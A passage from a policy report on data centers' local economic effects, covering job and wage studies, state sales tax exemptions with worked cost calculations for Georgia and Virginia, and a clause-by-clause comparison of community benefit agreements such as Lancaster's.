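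This is the best design of the four, but some reasons for canceling a project, such as a utility with no power to spare, could also slow a county's growth. That would make the counties where projects were built look better by comparison, so the true gain might be even smaller.

Yue and Zeng (2026), two business scholars at Georgia Tech, report much larger gains in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*. They compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer run. Nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties, where it reached 4.1%. It was negligible in less populous counties, although Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small fall in unemployment there. A plausible explanation is that a city already has the contractors,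 engineers and equipment suppliers that a data center needs, while a rural county has to bring them in, and they take their wages with them when they leave.

The 3.5% estimate is close to the figure that Bahar and Wright have since replaced, and it may be too high for the same reason. The gains build up slowly, which is consistent with a real effect that takes time, but also with counties that would have kept outgrowing their neighbors without a data center.

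Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, raise this objection to Yue and Zeng's design and try to avoid it with a "shift-share" method. When worldwide demand for data centers surges, a county beside a long-distance fiber line will, whatever its council does, get more of them than a county a hundred miles from the line. The researchers multiply each county's suitability, as it stood before the boom, by the growth of data centers outside the United States to predict how much the county's own data centers should have grown. They then use only this predicted growth to explain changes in jobs and prices. A local boom or a generous tax deal in Ohio cannot affect data center revenue in China, so it cannot distort the prediction.

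In the May 2026 version, which covers about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020, employment was 3.9% higher where data center revenue had grown by a factor of about 2.7. Comparing counties only with others in the same state reduced the difference to 2.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The method assumes that a county's early suitability affects jobs only through data centers. One of the two original measures was the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, and counties with large shares had many other reasons to prosper after 1995. In the revised version, Alvarez and colleagues use terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build, and the points where a data center can connect to the fiber. The new measure does not predict how counties fared before data centers spread, which supports the assumption, and the gain in employment persists.

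Hicks, the Ball State economist, studied only Texas, which publishes a register of data centers that receive tax breaks. He compared all 254 counties quarter by quarter from 2000 to 2024. The only clear effect was about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building construction with each opening. He found no net gain in the information sector as a whole. He estimated a gain of 153 data processing jobs per data center, but the estimate is so uncertain that he treats it as zero. He suspects that many of the new jobs are existing jobs that were reclassified. Since 2010, American telecommunications carriers have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000, and some of these may be the same people at the same companies.

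Hicks concludes that data centers create no net jobs, but his estimates don't rule out a small number. His estimate of 153 jobs falls within Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200, and an effect of that size would be hard to detect in one state.

| Study | Years | Comparison | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (Bahar and Wright, current version) | 2003–2024 | Built sites against canceled ones | 100 to 200 in a typical county |
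| Bahar and Wright, May version | 2003–2024 | Host counties against blends of others | 4.2% of private employment |
| Yue and Zeng | Before and after first opening | Host counties against similar ones | 3.5% on average, 4.1% in metropolitan counties |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | 1995–2020 | Predicted data center growth | 3.9%, or 2.6% and uncertain within states |
| Hicks | 2000–2024 | Texas counties with and without openings | 195 in building construction, no clear gain elsewhere |

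### Pay and house prices

The studies also disagree about pay. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by 5% in the longer run, and by more where a major technology company ran the data center. In May, Bahar and Wright reported a rise of about 3%, but now that they compare built sites with canceled ones, they find no change.

Alvarez and colleagues report that wages were 5.9% higher by 2020, but this figure does not support Yue and Zeng. It is the total that a county's residents declared on their tax returns, and the number of returns also rose by 5.9%. The county had more earners, but the average earner made no more than before. The same is true, or nearly true, at the three earlier dates they examined. Wages grew faster than returns only when they compared counties within the same state, by 5.6% to 4.2%. Total income grew by 8.2%, more than wages, so some residents must have gained from other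 sources, perhaps business profits or investments.

The studies agree that house prices rise. Bahar and Wright find an increase of 2% to 5%. Alvarez and colleagues' estimate for 2020 is an increase equal to 18% of the 1995 price, which is roughly 8% of the 2020 price because prices in the average county more than doubled over those 25 years. Their estimate also holds in the comparison within states, unlike their result for total employment.

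This benefits homeowners at renters' expense. If Bahar and Wright are right that wages stay flat, a renter who doesn't get one of the new jobs ends up slightly worse off. Announcements of jobs and investment rarely mention this cost.

### Electricity prices

Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center opened. They could measure this only in counties where the utility serves an area small enough for the effect to show, and they warn that the figure does not apply everywhere. By comparison, average residential rates nationwide rose by about 32% between July 2020 and July 2025, according to Brookings.

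Alvarez and colleagues' May estimate was much smaller. Prices rose 0.9% where data center revenue had grown by a factor of 2.7, and the increase nearly disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In the revised version they again report higher prices, but only some time after the data centers arrive. In contrast, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that doubling data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5%.

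These results can all be true, because the effect on prices depends on the utility. A utility with spare capacity can spread the fixed cost of its plants and lines over more sales, which lowers the price for everyone. One that has to build plants and lines for a data center may pass part of the cost on to other customers. A small utility has fewer customers to share that cost, which may be why Yue and Zeng found a price increase where they did.

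Most of this evidence covers years when spare capacity was easier to find. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report that American electricity demand grew by 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019 and by 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025. The fall in prices is therefore the result least likely to hold for data centers that open now.

### From older data centers to gigawatt campuses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from data centers planned before the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues' May data end in 2020, and the data of Hicks and of Bahar and Wright end in 2024. An estimate for the first ten years of operation can draw only on centers that opened by about 2014. Most existing data centers use less than 100 megawatts, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, and many older ones use 1 or 2. New requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000.

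Input–output models are unreliable for a project as large as OpenAI's Effingham campus. FGV Projetos warns in its study that its multipliers suit investments too small to change the surrounding economy, and that applying them to investments of tens of billions of reais can give unrealistic results. The Effingham campus, in one small county, would cost 100 billion reais at the study's exchange rate.

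The county studies give some guidance, at least on the direction of the effects. Permanent staff do not grow in proportion to electricity use. In their May paper, Bahar and Wright estimate that a typical campus of 100 to 500 megawatts employs 50 to 200 people, so the 400 jobs in Effingham are many for a data center, though few for its power. A gigawatt campus could easily bring more than the 100 to 200 jobs they find on average and still create very few relative to the money invested.

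Construction may matter more than it did for older centers. Bahar and Wright found in May that construction employment was still 11% higher six years after the first opening, because companies kept adding buildings. Effingham's five phases would keep builders in the county for years. Their need for housing could push up rents in a small county by more than any of these studies has measured.

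## Tax revenue: what is given up and what comes back

Data centers are better able to deliver promised tax revenue than promised jobs. "These are not job generators — these are real estate tax generators," said Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate program, in AJC's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* But the government that grants the largest tax break is usually not the one that collects the property tax. A state forgoes sales tax on servers, while the county or town collects property tax on the building and, in many places, on the servers inside it. County officials can therefore correctly report a windfall while state auditors correctly report a loss.

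A company puts $1 billion of servers in a $200 million building in Alder Falls. The state exempts the servers from its 6% sales tax and gives up $60 million. The town taxes property at 1%, so it collects $12 million in the first year and less each year as the servers age. Every five years the company replaces the servers, the state gives up another $60 million, and the town's revenue goes back up to $12 million. Over 20 years the state gives up $240 million and the town collects about $160 million.

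This example assumes that the company would have come to Alder Falls without the exemption. If it would have gone elsewhere, the state gave up nothing, because there would have been no servers to tax. Most of the dispute over these exemptions is therefore about the but-for share, the fraction of projects that would not have come without them.

Host communities also lose some sales tax. A state's exemption typically covers the local part of the tax too, so the town has no say, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a study by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First. The study estimates the loss to Georgia's localities at $136 million for 2025. A newer Good Jobs First estimate, reported in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*, is $1.1 billion for 2026. Texas exempts companies only from the state tax, not the local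 tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group.

### Why the cost grows without a new deal

A property tax abatement runs out after a set number of years, but a sales tax exemption applies again each time the company buys servers. LeRoy and Tarczynska put the life of a server at two to five years. They found no state that capped what one company or site could save, and six states where the exemption never expired. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. At a 6% tax rate, exempting $1 billion of equipment gives up $60 million a year in tax, which the company can save without hiring anyone new.

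Minnesota, where no new center has qualified since 2020, still gave up another $346 million from 2021 to 2024, based on yearly figures from Justice and Shepherd. Washington State appears to forgo more tax revenue on replacement equipment than on original equipment. The governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year from the new tax on replacement servers and a little over $25 million a year from ending the rest of the exemption, Robinson reported.

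State forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the cost of data center tax exemptions, so legislators approved them without knowing how much revenue their states would lose. In February 2023 the Texas comptroller expected the state's exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, then raised that estimate to $1 billion 23 months later. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion. Ohio had projected a loss of $136 million, but Governor Mike DeWine revealed that it was $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

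### Georgia's correction

In December 2025, Georgia's state auditors published an evaluation of the state's data center tax exemption, which cost $474.2 million in state tax in fiscal 2025. They wrote that, in return, data centers had created 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 jobs in operations. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that the auditors cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641 in January without explaining the error.

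Each new figure is 30% of the old one, which suggests why the figures changed. The evaluation is based on *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) by Justice and Shepherd, the two University of Georgia researchers who also studied Minnesota. They estimated that 30% of Georgia's data centers were there because of the exemption and that the other 70% would have come anyway. The first version of the summary had attributed every job to the exemption. The larger figures are probably still the estimate for all of Georgia's data centers, while the smaller ones are the jobs the state gained from the exemption. GPB, however, reported that data centers had "actually" produced the lower number.

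The revised summary contains another inconsistency. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reports $34.6 million in state tax from construction and $6.9 million from operations. The total, $41.5 million, is 8.8% of the $474.2 million forgone, but the table gives the fiscal return as 4%, and the summary does not explain the lower figure. The table's cost per job, $42,646, is also easy to misread because it is the net loss divided by construction and operating jobs together. Dividing by operating jobs alone gives about $264,000 for a single year.

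The same university institute had reached a very different conclusion three years earlier, estimating in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022) that 90% of the state's large data centers would not be there without the exemption. Too few companies had used the exemption for the revenue department to release real figures, so the researchers modeled a hypothetical $800 million center. The state would give up about $80 million in tax revenue on it and get back $19.4 million during construction, plus about $250,000 a year afterward.

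Both evaluations compare new tax revenue with all the tax forgone, but the state loses only the tax that companies would have paid if they had come anyway. Under the 2022 assumptions, that is 10% of $80 million, or $8 million, so the state gains. Under the 2025 assumptions, it is 70% of $474.2 million, or $332 million, against $41.5 million in new revenue, so the state loses about $290 million a year. The gain became a loss mainly because the assumed but-for share, the portion of activity that depends on the exemption, fell from 90% to 30%.

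### Why the estimates differ so much

The 90% figure comes from a 2019 review by Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC. Justice and Shepherd note that it matched what people in the industry were saying at the time, that a tax break might not "seal the deal" but the lack of one could "kill the deal". For Minnesota, they instead built a statistical model from a database of American data centers that were operating, under construction or announced. Their estimate for the state fell from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024. They point out that other states now offer similar breaks, and that an established market such as northern Virginia grows quickly once it has skilled workers and suppliers.

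Virginia's auditors cited the same competition between states as the reason for their high figure. Both arguments have some merit. An exemption that every neighboring state also offers won't make a state stand out, but a state that drops its exemption alone may lose projects to its neighbors. Raul Martynek, who runs the data center developer DataBank, told AJC that the industry would "go somewhere else" if Georgia rejected the incentives, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. However, a model fitted to years when most states offered exemptions is based on few examples of states without one.

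A single share also may not fit every project. A company that needs to be close to customers in Atlanta or Washington, D.C., has fewer alternative sites than one looking for a place for AI training, which can be done far from users. The exemption may therefore matter more for the new AI campuses than for the older centers in the data.

### Virginia's sum, worked in full

Virginia published one of the fullest accounts of a sales tax exemption in January 2026. Companies reported investing $80.6 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and saving $3.23 billion in sales tax. The state's economic development agency estimated that these investments would bring in $5.35 billion in other taxes over five years, with $3.63 billion going to localities and $1.72 billion to the state. Assuming that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption, the Virginia Department of Taxation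 reported that the exemption left the state and its localities $1.25 billion better off.

Call the tax savings C, the modeled revenue R and the but-for share b. The calculation then has three steps:

1. With the exemption, the net revenue is R − C, or $2.11 billion.
2. Without it, only a share of 1 − b of the centers would have come, but they would have paid sales tax as well. That gives (1 − b)(R + C), or $0.86 billion when b is 90%.
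3. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives b(R + C) − 2C, or $1.25 billion.

This formula subtracts C twice when it should subtract it once. An exemption is uncollected tax, not a payment, and R already leaves out the sales tax on exempt servers, so with the exemption the governments collect R, not R − C. The difference between what they would collect with and without the exemption is b(R + C) − C, which is $4.49 billion when b is 90%. This is consistent with a limitation the department lists, that the true cost would exclude tax forgone on centers that would not otherwise have come.

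If the 90% share is right, Virginia's officials therefore understated the case for their exemption. If Georgia's 30% is closer to the truth, the exemption loses money under either formula. The table gives the gain or loss in billions of dollars. The $1.25 billion is Virginia's figure, and the rest are this report's calculations.

| But-for share | Virginia's formula | Corrected formula | State's part | Localities' part |
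|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.25 | +4.49 | +1.31 | +3.18 |
| 75% | About 0 | +3.20 | +0.70 | +2.51 |
| 50% | −2.18 | +1.06 | −0.33 | +1.39 |
| 30% | −3.89 | −0.66 | −1.15 | +0.49 |

Virginia's formula breaks even at a share of about 75%, and the corrected formula at about 38%. The last two columns divide the corrected total between the state and its localities. The state breaks even at about 58% and the localities at about 19%. At 30%, the localities still gain nearly half a billion dollars, while the state loses more than twice that. A county may therefore want a data center and a state legislator may want to end the exemption even if both accept the same figures.

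The calculation takes Virginia's R and C as given. It assumes that the centers the exemption attracted paid as much tax as the others, and that companies would buy the same equipment if they had to pay tax on it. The split between state and localities is based on fiscal 2023, when the state bore about 74% of the forgone tax. The calculation ignores local tax breaks, as Virginia's model did.

R may be too high. The development agency counted taxes from existing data center jobs as a result of the exemption, reasoning that a center might close if it couldn't replace its servers. It then added two overlapping five-year periods, so it appears to have counted many of the same workers' taxes twice. In the other direction, the model leaves out some smaller taxes, such as the one on electricity use, and stops after five years, although the buildings will last longer. The companies reported their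 own investments, jobs and savings, and nobody independently checked these figures.

### What 22 cents on the dollar means

In November 2026, Virginia's JLARC reported a much worse return for the state. From fiscal 2021 to 2025, the exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year, while the activity it attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar forgone, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Minnesota's figures for 2024 show a return of about 21 cents.

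The 22-cent figure leaves out property tax, the main revenue localities get from data centers. Like Georgia's figures, it also counts every dollar the centers saved as a dollar the state lost. If 90% of the savings went to centers that came only because of the exemption, as JLARC's 2019 estimate implies, the state gave up only about $81 million a year and came out ahead. It would break even at about 78%. The 22-cent figure therefore doesn't show whether Virginia lost money, though it clearly did if its share matched Georgia's.

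Supporters of the exemption prefer to measure economic activity. The exemption creates more jobs and personal income than any other Virginia incentive, partly because it is so large, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026). JLARC found that each dollar of exemption added about $6 to the state's economy, as Scott reported. The state recovers only 22 cents of that dollar because it collects less than 4 cents in tax on each dollar of economic activity. The exemption may well benefit residents even though it reduces state revenue.

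A fairer test is to compare the exemptions with other uses of the money. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar Minnesota gave up in exemptions added 98 cents to its economy, while a dollar collected and spent on public services would have added $1.19.

### Where the money arrived

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the clearest case of a host community that received the revenue. It expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is about two-thirds of what the tax exemption saved all data center companies in Virginia combined in fiscal 2025. AJC reported that officials in some northern Virginia counties have used the money to cut residents' property tax rates.

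JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) examined five localities with relatively mature data center markets. Data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of their total revenue, depending partly on market size and the local tax rate. Some localities had sharply cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract the industry, which also reduced what they could collect from it.

Washington's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC) found in its first review that property values and property tax rose in rural Washington, including Quincy and the rest of Grant County, as legislators had hoped. A workgroup convened by the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) looked at one parcel in East Wenatchee, in neighboring Douglas County, and credited data centers with lowering its tax rate from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025. On a home worth $400,000 in both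 years, that would cut the bill by $800. But the rate can also fall because existing homes rise in value, and one parcel's rate doesn't show how much of the drop came from data centers.

In Georgia most of the promised revenue has yet to arrive, because the centers are new:

| Site | Local revenue expected | Progress when AJC reported in early 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Union City | $198 million, after a $75 million tax break | Under construction | Not yet due |
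| Edged, Tilford Yard, Atlanta | $65 million over ten years, after a $32 million tax break | One of three buildings done | Not yet due |
| QTS, Fayetteville | Benefits from 2027 or 2028 | Pays $1.2 million a year, up from $36,000 in 2021 | Not yet due |

Local tax breaks in Georgia reduce revenue less than the state's exemption does. Justice and Shepherd averaged four projects near Atlanta to model a typical complex worth more than $2 billion. Its annual property tax bill would be $33.6 million, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect about $27.8 million. Deals vary widely, and some localities waive part of the tax in exchange for payments into a betterment fund. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 to stop seeking local property tax breaks.

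The typical complex pays that much only if the county values it at what it cost. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, values one four-building QTS campus at about $223 million, although company officials have called it a multibillion-dollar investment. Julian Bene, a former board member of the city's development authority, told the AJC that appraisers seem to ignore the values developers state when they apply for tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser replied that its commercial assessments meet state standards. Low valuations may be partly sensible because nobody knows what a data center built today will be worth in ten years, but they affect residents in the same way as a tax break that no one voted on.

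### Losses that states don't report

Fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to a Good Jobs First report described in *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (Hardy, 2026). They are Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. A year earlier, Good Jobs First had counted 12.

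Some states don't publish figures on lost tax revenue because no agency collects them, and others because tax privacy law forbids it. Indiana's analysts wrote in 2024 that too few companies had claimed the exemption for them to release a total. In December 2026, a study commissioned by the state put the loss since 2019 at at least $825 million, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026).

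Some states have stopped reporting or tracking the revenue they give up. Illinois stopped giving an annual revenue loss in its data center report for fiscal 2023, Hong reported. Pennsylvania used to refund the tax after companies paid it, which left a record of every claim. According to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026), the state switched in 2021 to a waiver that nobody tracks, so it can't say exactly how much it loses on purchases by Amazon, which already uses the exemption.

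An accounting rule arguably requires each of these states to publish a total. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets financial reporting standards for American state and local governments, issued Statement No. 77 (GASB 77) in 2015. It requires governments to disclose each year the revenue they give up through tax abatements, which it defines as agreements in which a government forgoes tax revenue and a company promises to do something of public benefit in return.

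LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that data center exemptions fit this definition because companies get them in exchange for investment or jobs. A state could reply that an exemption open to any company that meets a statute's terms is part of the tax code, not an agreement. That reply is weaker where each company signs a memorandum with the state, as in Virginia, which does report the loss in its audited accounts. It also fits poorly with officials' public descriptions of the exemptions as a bargain in which the company gives something back.

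GASB 77 would give residents a statewide total at best. Residents could not see how much any one company saved, so they could not compare its savings with the jobs and taxes it had promised their town.

### States halt, narrow or keep the exemption in 2026

Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's data center tax exemption in June 2026, and Illinois then paused its program indefinitely. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that Arizona's state budget froze its exemption through 2029. TechRadar, citing The Information, put the resulting rise in data center costs at 7% or more.

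Washington State ended its tax exemption only for replacement servers. The law firm Venable explains in *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) that legislators may see replacements as less likely to bring new development, since the building is already there. But a company choosing a site adds up its costs over 15 to 20 years, according to Virginia's JLARC, and those costs include the later servers. Ending the exemption for replacements therefore still makes it less valuable to newcomers, but it stops the state's cost from growing indefinitely.

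Other states made smaller changes. Alabama shortened the period in which companies can use its subsidies, and Oregon, which has no sales tax, paused its own subsidies while it studies them. North Carolina's budget negotiators agreed in July to trim the state's exemption, although Governor Josh Stein wanted to end it (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*). In June, both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed language repealing that state's exemption, but no repeal reached the governor.

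Georgia and Virginia, the two states whose evaluations have drawn the most attention, have so far kept their exemptions. In Georgia, none of the 2026 bills to pause or limit the exemption passed, according to the Compute Law Blog, and the exemption runs until the end of 2031. Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption. The eventual compromise kept it in place until at least 2035, added rules on noise and water cooling, and required a study of the exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*.

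More changes are likely. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending the state's exemption, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul intends to seek repeal for large data centers, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives*. According to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026), Wisconsin legislators added the exemption to a budget after an identical bill failed to get a Senate hearing, and before the November election both major candidates for governor supported ending it.

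The halts should produce better evidence on the but-for share than any of the models. If developers keep announcing projects in Ohio and Arizona without the exemptions, the share was low, and those states were forgoing tax on centers they would have had anyway. If the projects move to Indiana or Texas, the share was high, and the counties that had counted on the property tax will be the first to lose revenue. But as more states act together, developers have fewer places to move to, so the results may show what happens when many states end their exemptions at once rather than when one state does so alone.

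## What data center developers agree to pay and do

A town that wants more from a data center than property tax has to get the promise in writing, and until 2026 towns could rarely see what others had obtained. That year, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists searched for signed agreements. According to their *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, they started with blog posts by Brookings and Columbia University, which led them to Cedar Rapids, Iowa; St. Louis, Missouri; and El Paso, Texas. They then searched local news for other deals and filed public records requests for contracts that governments hadn't published. They had eight agreements over the summer, and the comparison they published afterward covered ten.

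The search could find only deals that a reporter had mentioned or that a records office was willing to release, so the ten are not a random sample. Not all ten entries are final agreements. The document listed for Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis of the deal, and the St. Louis entry refers to a final agreement still to come.

### What the ten agreements cover

The Federation of American Scientists counted how many agreements mention each subject. An agreement can mention a subject without including a firm term on it, so the table also shows how many include one, based on the same entries.

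| Subject | Agreements that mention it | Agreements with a firm term |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 9 | 6 grant a local tax break |
| Reporting and transparency | 9 | 4 require a yearly report or certification |
| Money for the community | 8 | 6 fix an amount |
| Jobs | 7 | 3 attach a financial penalty to a shortfall |
| Energy | 6 | 3 set a clean energy target |
| Water | 6 | 2 cap daily use in gallons |
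| Noise | 5 | 2 set a decibel limit |
| Electronic waste | 2 | 1 requires a certified recycler |

The columns differ most on issues that directly affect neighbors. El Paso counts toward the water total only because its agreement refers to a separate contract with the water utility. In Festus, Missouri, the noise limit of 60 decibels at the nearest homes is already required by city code. DeKalb, Illinois, counts toward the transparency total, but its agreement makes building plans confidential and gives the developer time to redact documents before the city releases them.

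The contracts are most precise about money. This makes sense for both sides, because a developer can budget for a fixed payment more easily than for an open-ended duty to limit noise, and a city can tell whether a payment has arrived.

### Lancaster, clause by clause

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has the only agreement of the ten that deals mainly with community benefits. The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, is converting a former RR Donnelley plant on Greenfield Road into two data center buildings and plans a third building of about a million square feet on Harrisburg Pike. The first tenant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI. The agreement went to a council vote on November 20, 2025, and runs for 20 years, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The details below come from the November draft of the City of Lancaster's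 *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), and the signed text may differ in places.

The owners promise $20 million, half to an economic development fund at a local foundation and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. For each of the two Greenfield Road buildings, they will pay $5 million when its construction loan first pays out and another $5 million within 30 days of opening. No payment is tied to the Harrisburg Pike building, the largest of the three. A letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the city if the owners don't, backs the full amount, although the city can accept a guarantee from a large company instead.

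An early payment of $250,000 funds a plan for spending the foundation's half. Columbia Law School adds this payment to the total, making it $20.25 million, but the draft deducts it from the first installment.

Developers help decide how the money is spent. A committee of six allocates the foundation's money by majority vote, and the owners of the two Greenfield Road buildings hold two of the seats. The other four go to a city planning director, the foundation, the local economic development company and a mayoral appointee. No seat is reserved for residents of the surrounding neighborhoods.

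The clean energy clause requires all electricity to be "derived from clean energy sources", but an owner can satisfy it by buying renewable energy credits, which are tradable certificates that someone in the United States generated clean power. The owner needs to show only a ten-year contract before the building opens. The draft then treats the duty as "conclusively satisfied" for the whole term, so the owner has no obligation to buy clean power in the second decade.

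An owner who contracts for only 80% clean electricity for a Greenfield Road building makes a single payment of $2.5 million, unless the owner takes the easier route of buying credits. The city may therefore never receive the payment. If the building draws 150 megawatts around the clock, half the maximum reported for the Lancaster project, the remaining 20% comes to about 2.6 million megawatt-hours over ten years. The payment then works out to roughly a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which is too small to affect what kind of power a company buys.

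The draft's clearest limit is on water, at 20,000 gallons a day for each campus. That is about what 65 American households use, according to Columbia Law School. The site's previous user took 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The yearly report that the owners must present to the council covers only clean energy, so a resident would have to get the water figure from the city.

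The draft's noise clause forbids each campus to exceed the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks. It defines background as the quietest one-hour average measured before construction, with separate limits for day and night. The Federation and Columbia both criticize the clause because it contains no decibel figure. That criticism is only partly fair, because the clause will produce numerical limits, probably strict ones, once an engineer takes the measurements.

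The agreement's noise terms have three weaknesses. Demolition at Greenfield Road began in August 2025, three months before the agreement, so if nobody measured the baseline before then, it could include noise from heavy machinery. Each campus has its own limit, and the two together could be louder than either alone. After the noise test at completion, the city can require another in response to complaints only once every two years.

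The draft's background section gives 150 staff per campus as a projection. For local hiring, the owners were to write a plan within 60 days, in consultation with the city, and choose their own percentage goals. By contrast, the *Community Benefits Agreement Template* that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, offers to local groups starts from a requirement that residents fill at least 40% to 50% of the jobs.

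### What Lancaster had received by late 2026

Under section 10.2 of the draft, the $250,000 is an owner's only obligation for a site until the owner has every approval with no appeals pending, has closed on a construction loan and has begun building. Until then, the water and noise limits do not apply.

Keystone Newsroom (2025) reported that one resident's zoning appeal was still pending in December 2025, after construction had begun. Under the clause as written, that appeal alone would have delayed nearly everything the developer had promised. A resident who goes to court to stop the project therefore delays the benefits for everybody else, which seems a poor incentive in an agreement meant to win people over.

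The agreement may also let a developer that doesn't borrow avoid paying. The payment clauses make the money due when construction starts in that case, but section 10.2 overrides them and makes payment conditional on a construction loan. A court might well decide that the parties never meant to excuse a developer that didn't need a loan, but the city would have to make that argument.

The *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026), from Senator McCormick's office, describes a $6 billion project with about 175 operational jobs and a first phase under construction by July 2026. If the loan for the first building has closed and no appeal remains, the owners owe $4.75 million on top of the planning money. The city's page on the agreement lists the payments due but none received. The draft makes documents delivered under it public records, subject to the usual exceptions, so anyone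 can request them. The water and noise limits and the clean energy promise are not yet due because neither campus has opened.

Lancaster has earned money from the project through an ordinary permit fee. Keystone Newsroom reported that the construction permit for the first phase of the first building cost $7.8 million, which is more than the building's first installment under the agreement.

The city has kept its own promise, made in the draft, that the zoning rules it was writing for data centers would not affect these two sites. In July 2026 the council voted to let both projects continue under the new ordinance, as Mahfuz (2026) reported in *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers*. Protection from later rules is valuable to a developer with billions of dollars to spend over several years, and other agreements include it. DeKalb's later ordinances don't bind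 its developer unless the developer accepts them, and Frederick County, Maryland, agreed to freeze its zoning laws during construction.

### The other nine

The agreements differ most in how much money they promise and how much tax they waive.

| Place | Money for the community | Local tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None from the city |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | None in the agreement |
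| St. Louis, Missouri | About $16 million | None |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% of most tax on equipment, for 15 to 20 years |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75% to 100% of tax on equipment, for 25 years |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Estimated $529 million in rebates |
| Marysville, Ohio | Estimated $1.2 million a year, plus adjustments | All property tax on each new building, for 15 years |
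| El Paso, Texas | None listed | Up to an estimated $550 million |
| DeKalb, Illinois | None listed | Half the city's electricity tax, for 20 years |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projected sums, at the developer's discretion | None in the agreement |

Pima County's memorandum is the weakest of these agreements on money. It gives explicit sums for several purposes, but they are projections, and the developer alone decides whether to pay them. In this report's terms, they are closer to pledges than to contract terms, even though they appear in a signed document. The environmental commitments are firmer. The developer must cool the servers with air and use water only for domestic purposes, which makes the site's water demand similar to that of an ordinary commercial building.

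Marysville's payments, like its job figures, are estimates, and a separate donation agreement governs who gets them. The tax exemption is definite, but almost everything a resident might cite from the deal is a forecast.

In St. Louis, by contrast, the developer of a data center in the Armory district agreed not to seek any abatement or subsidy and to pay $30 per square foot. Lancaster's $20 million comes to about $19 per square foot for the two buildings that trigger payments and about $10 across all three. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) adds mandatory conditions in nine areas, which bind the developer even if the two sides never finish the final agreement.

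St. Louis also obtained a partial guarantee of its tax forecast, a better one than any other town obtained. The city expects $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years, and from 2029 it will compare each year's revenue with the projection. The developer will owe $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall, according to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*. If the center brought in $100 million less than forecast, the developer would pay $15 million, and the city and its schools would still be $85 million short.

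In Festus, the developer owes $3 million a year for five years, then $5 million a year for five more, plus $5 million for a fire station. These payments all depend on the developer receiving its tax abatement. The annual payments stop after year 10 but the abatement continues to year 25, so the later years deserve scrutiny before a community signs. The developer must also pay for new roads and utility lines, and owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet can sell through a voluntary buyout program.

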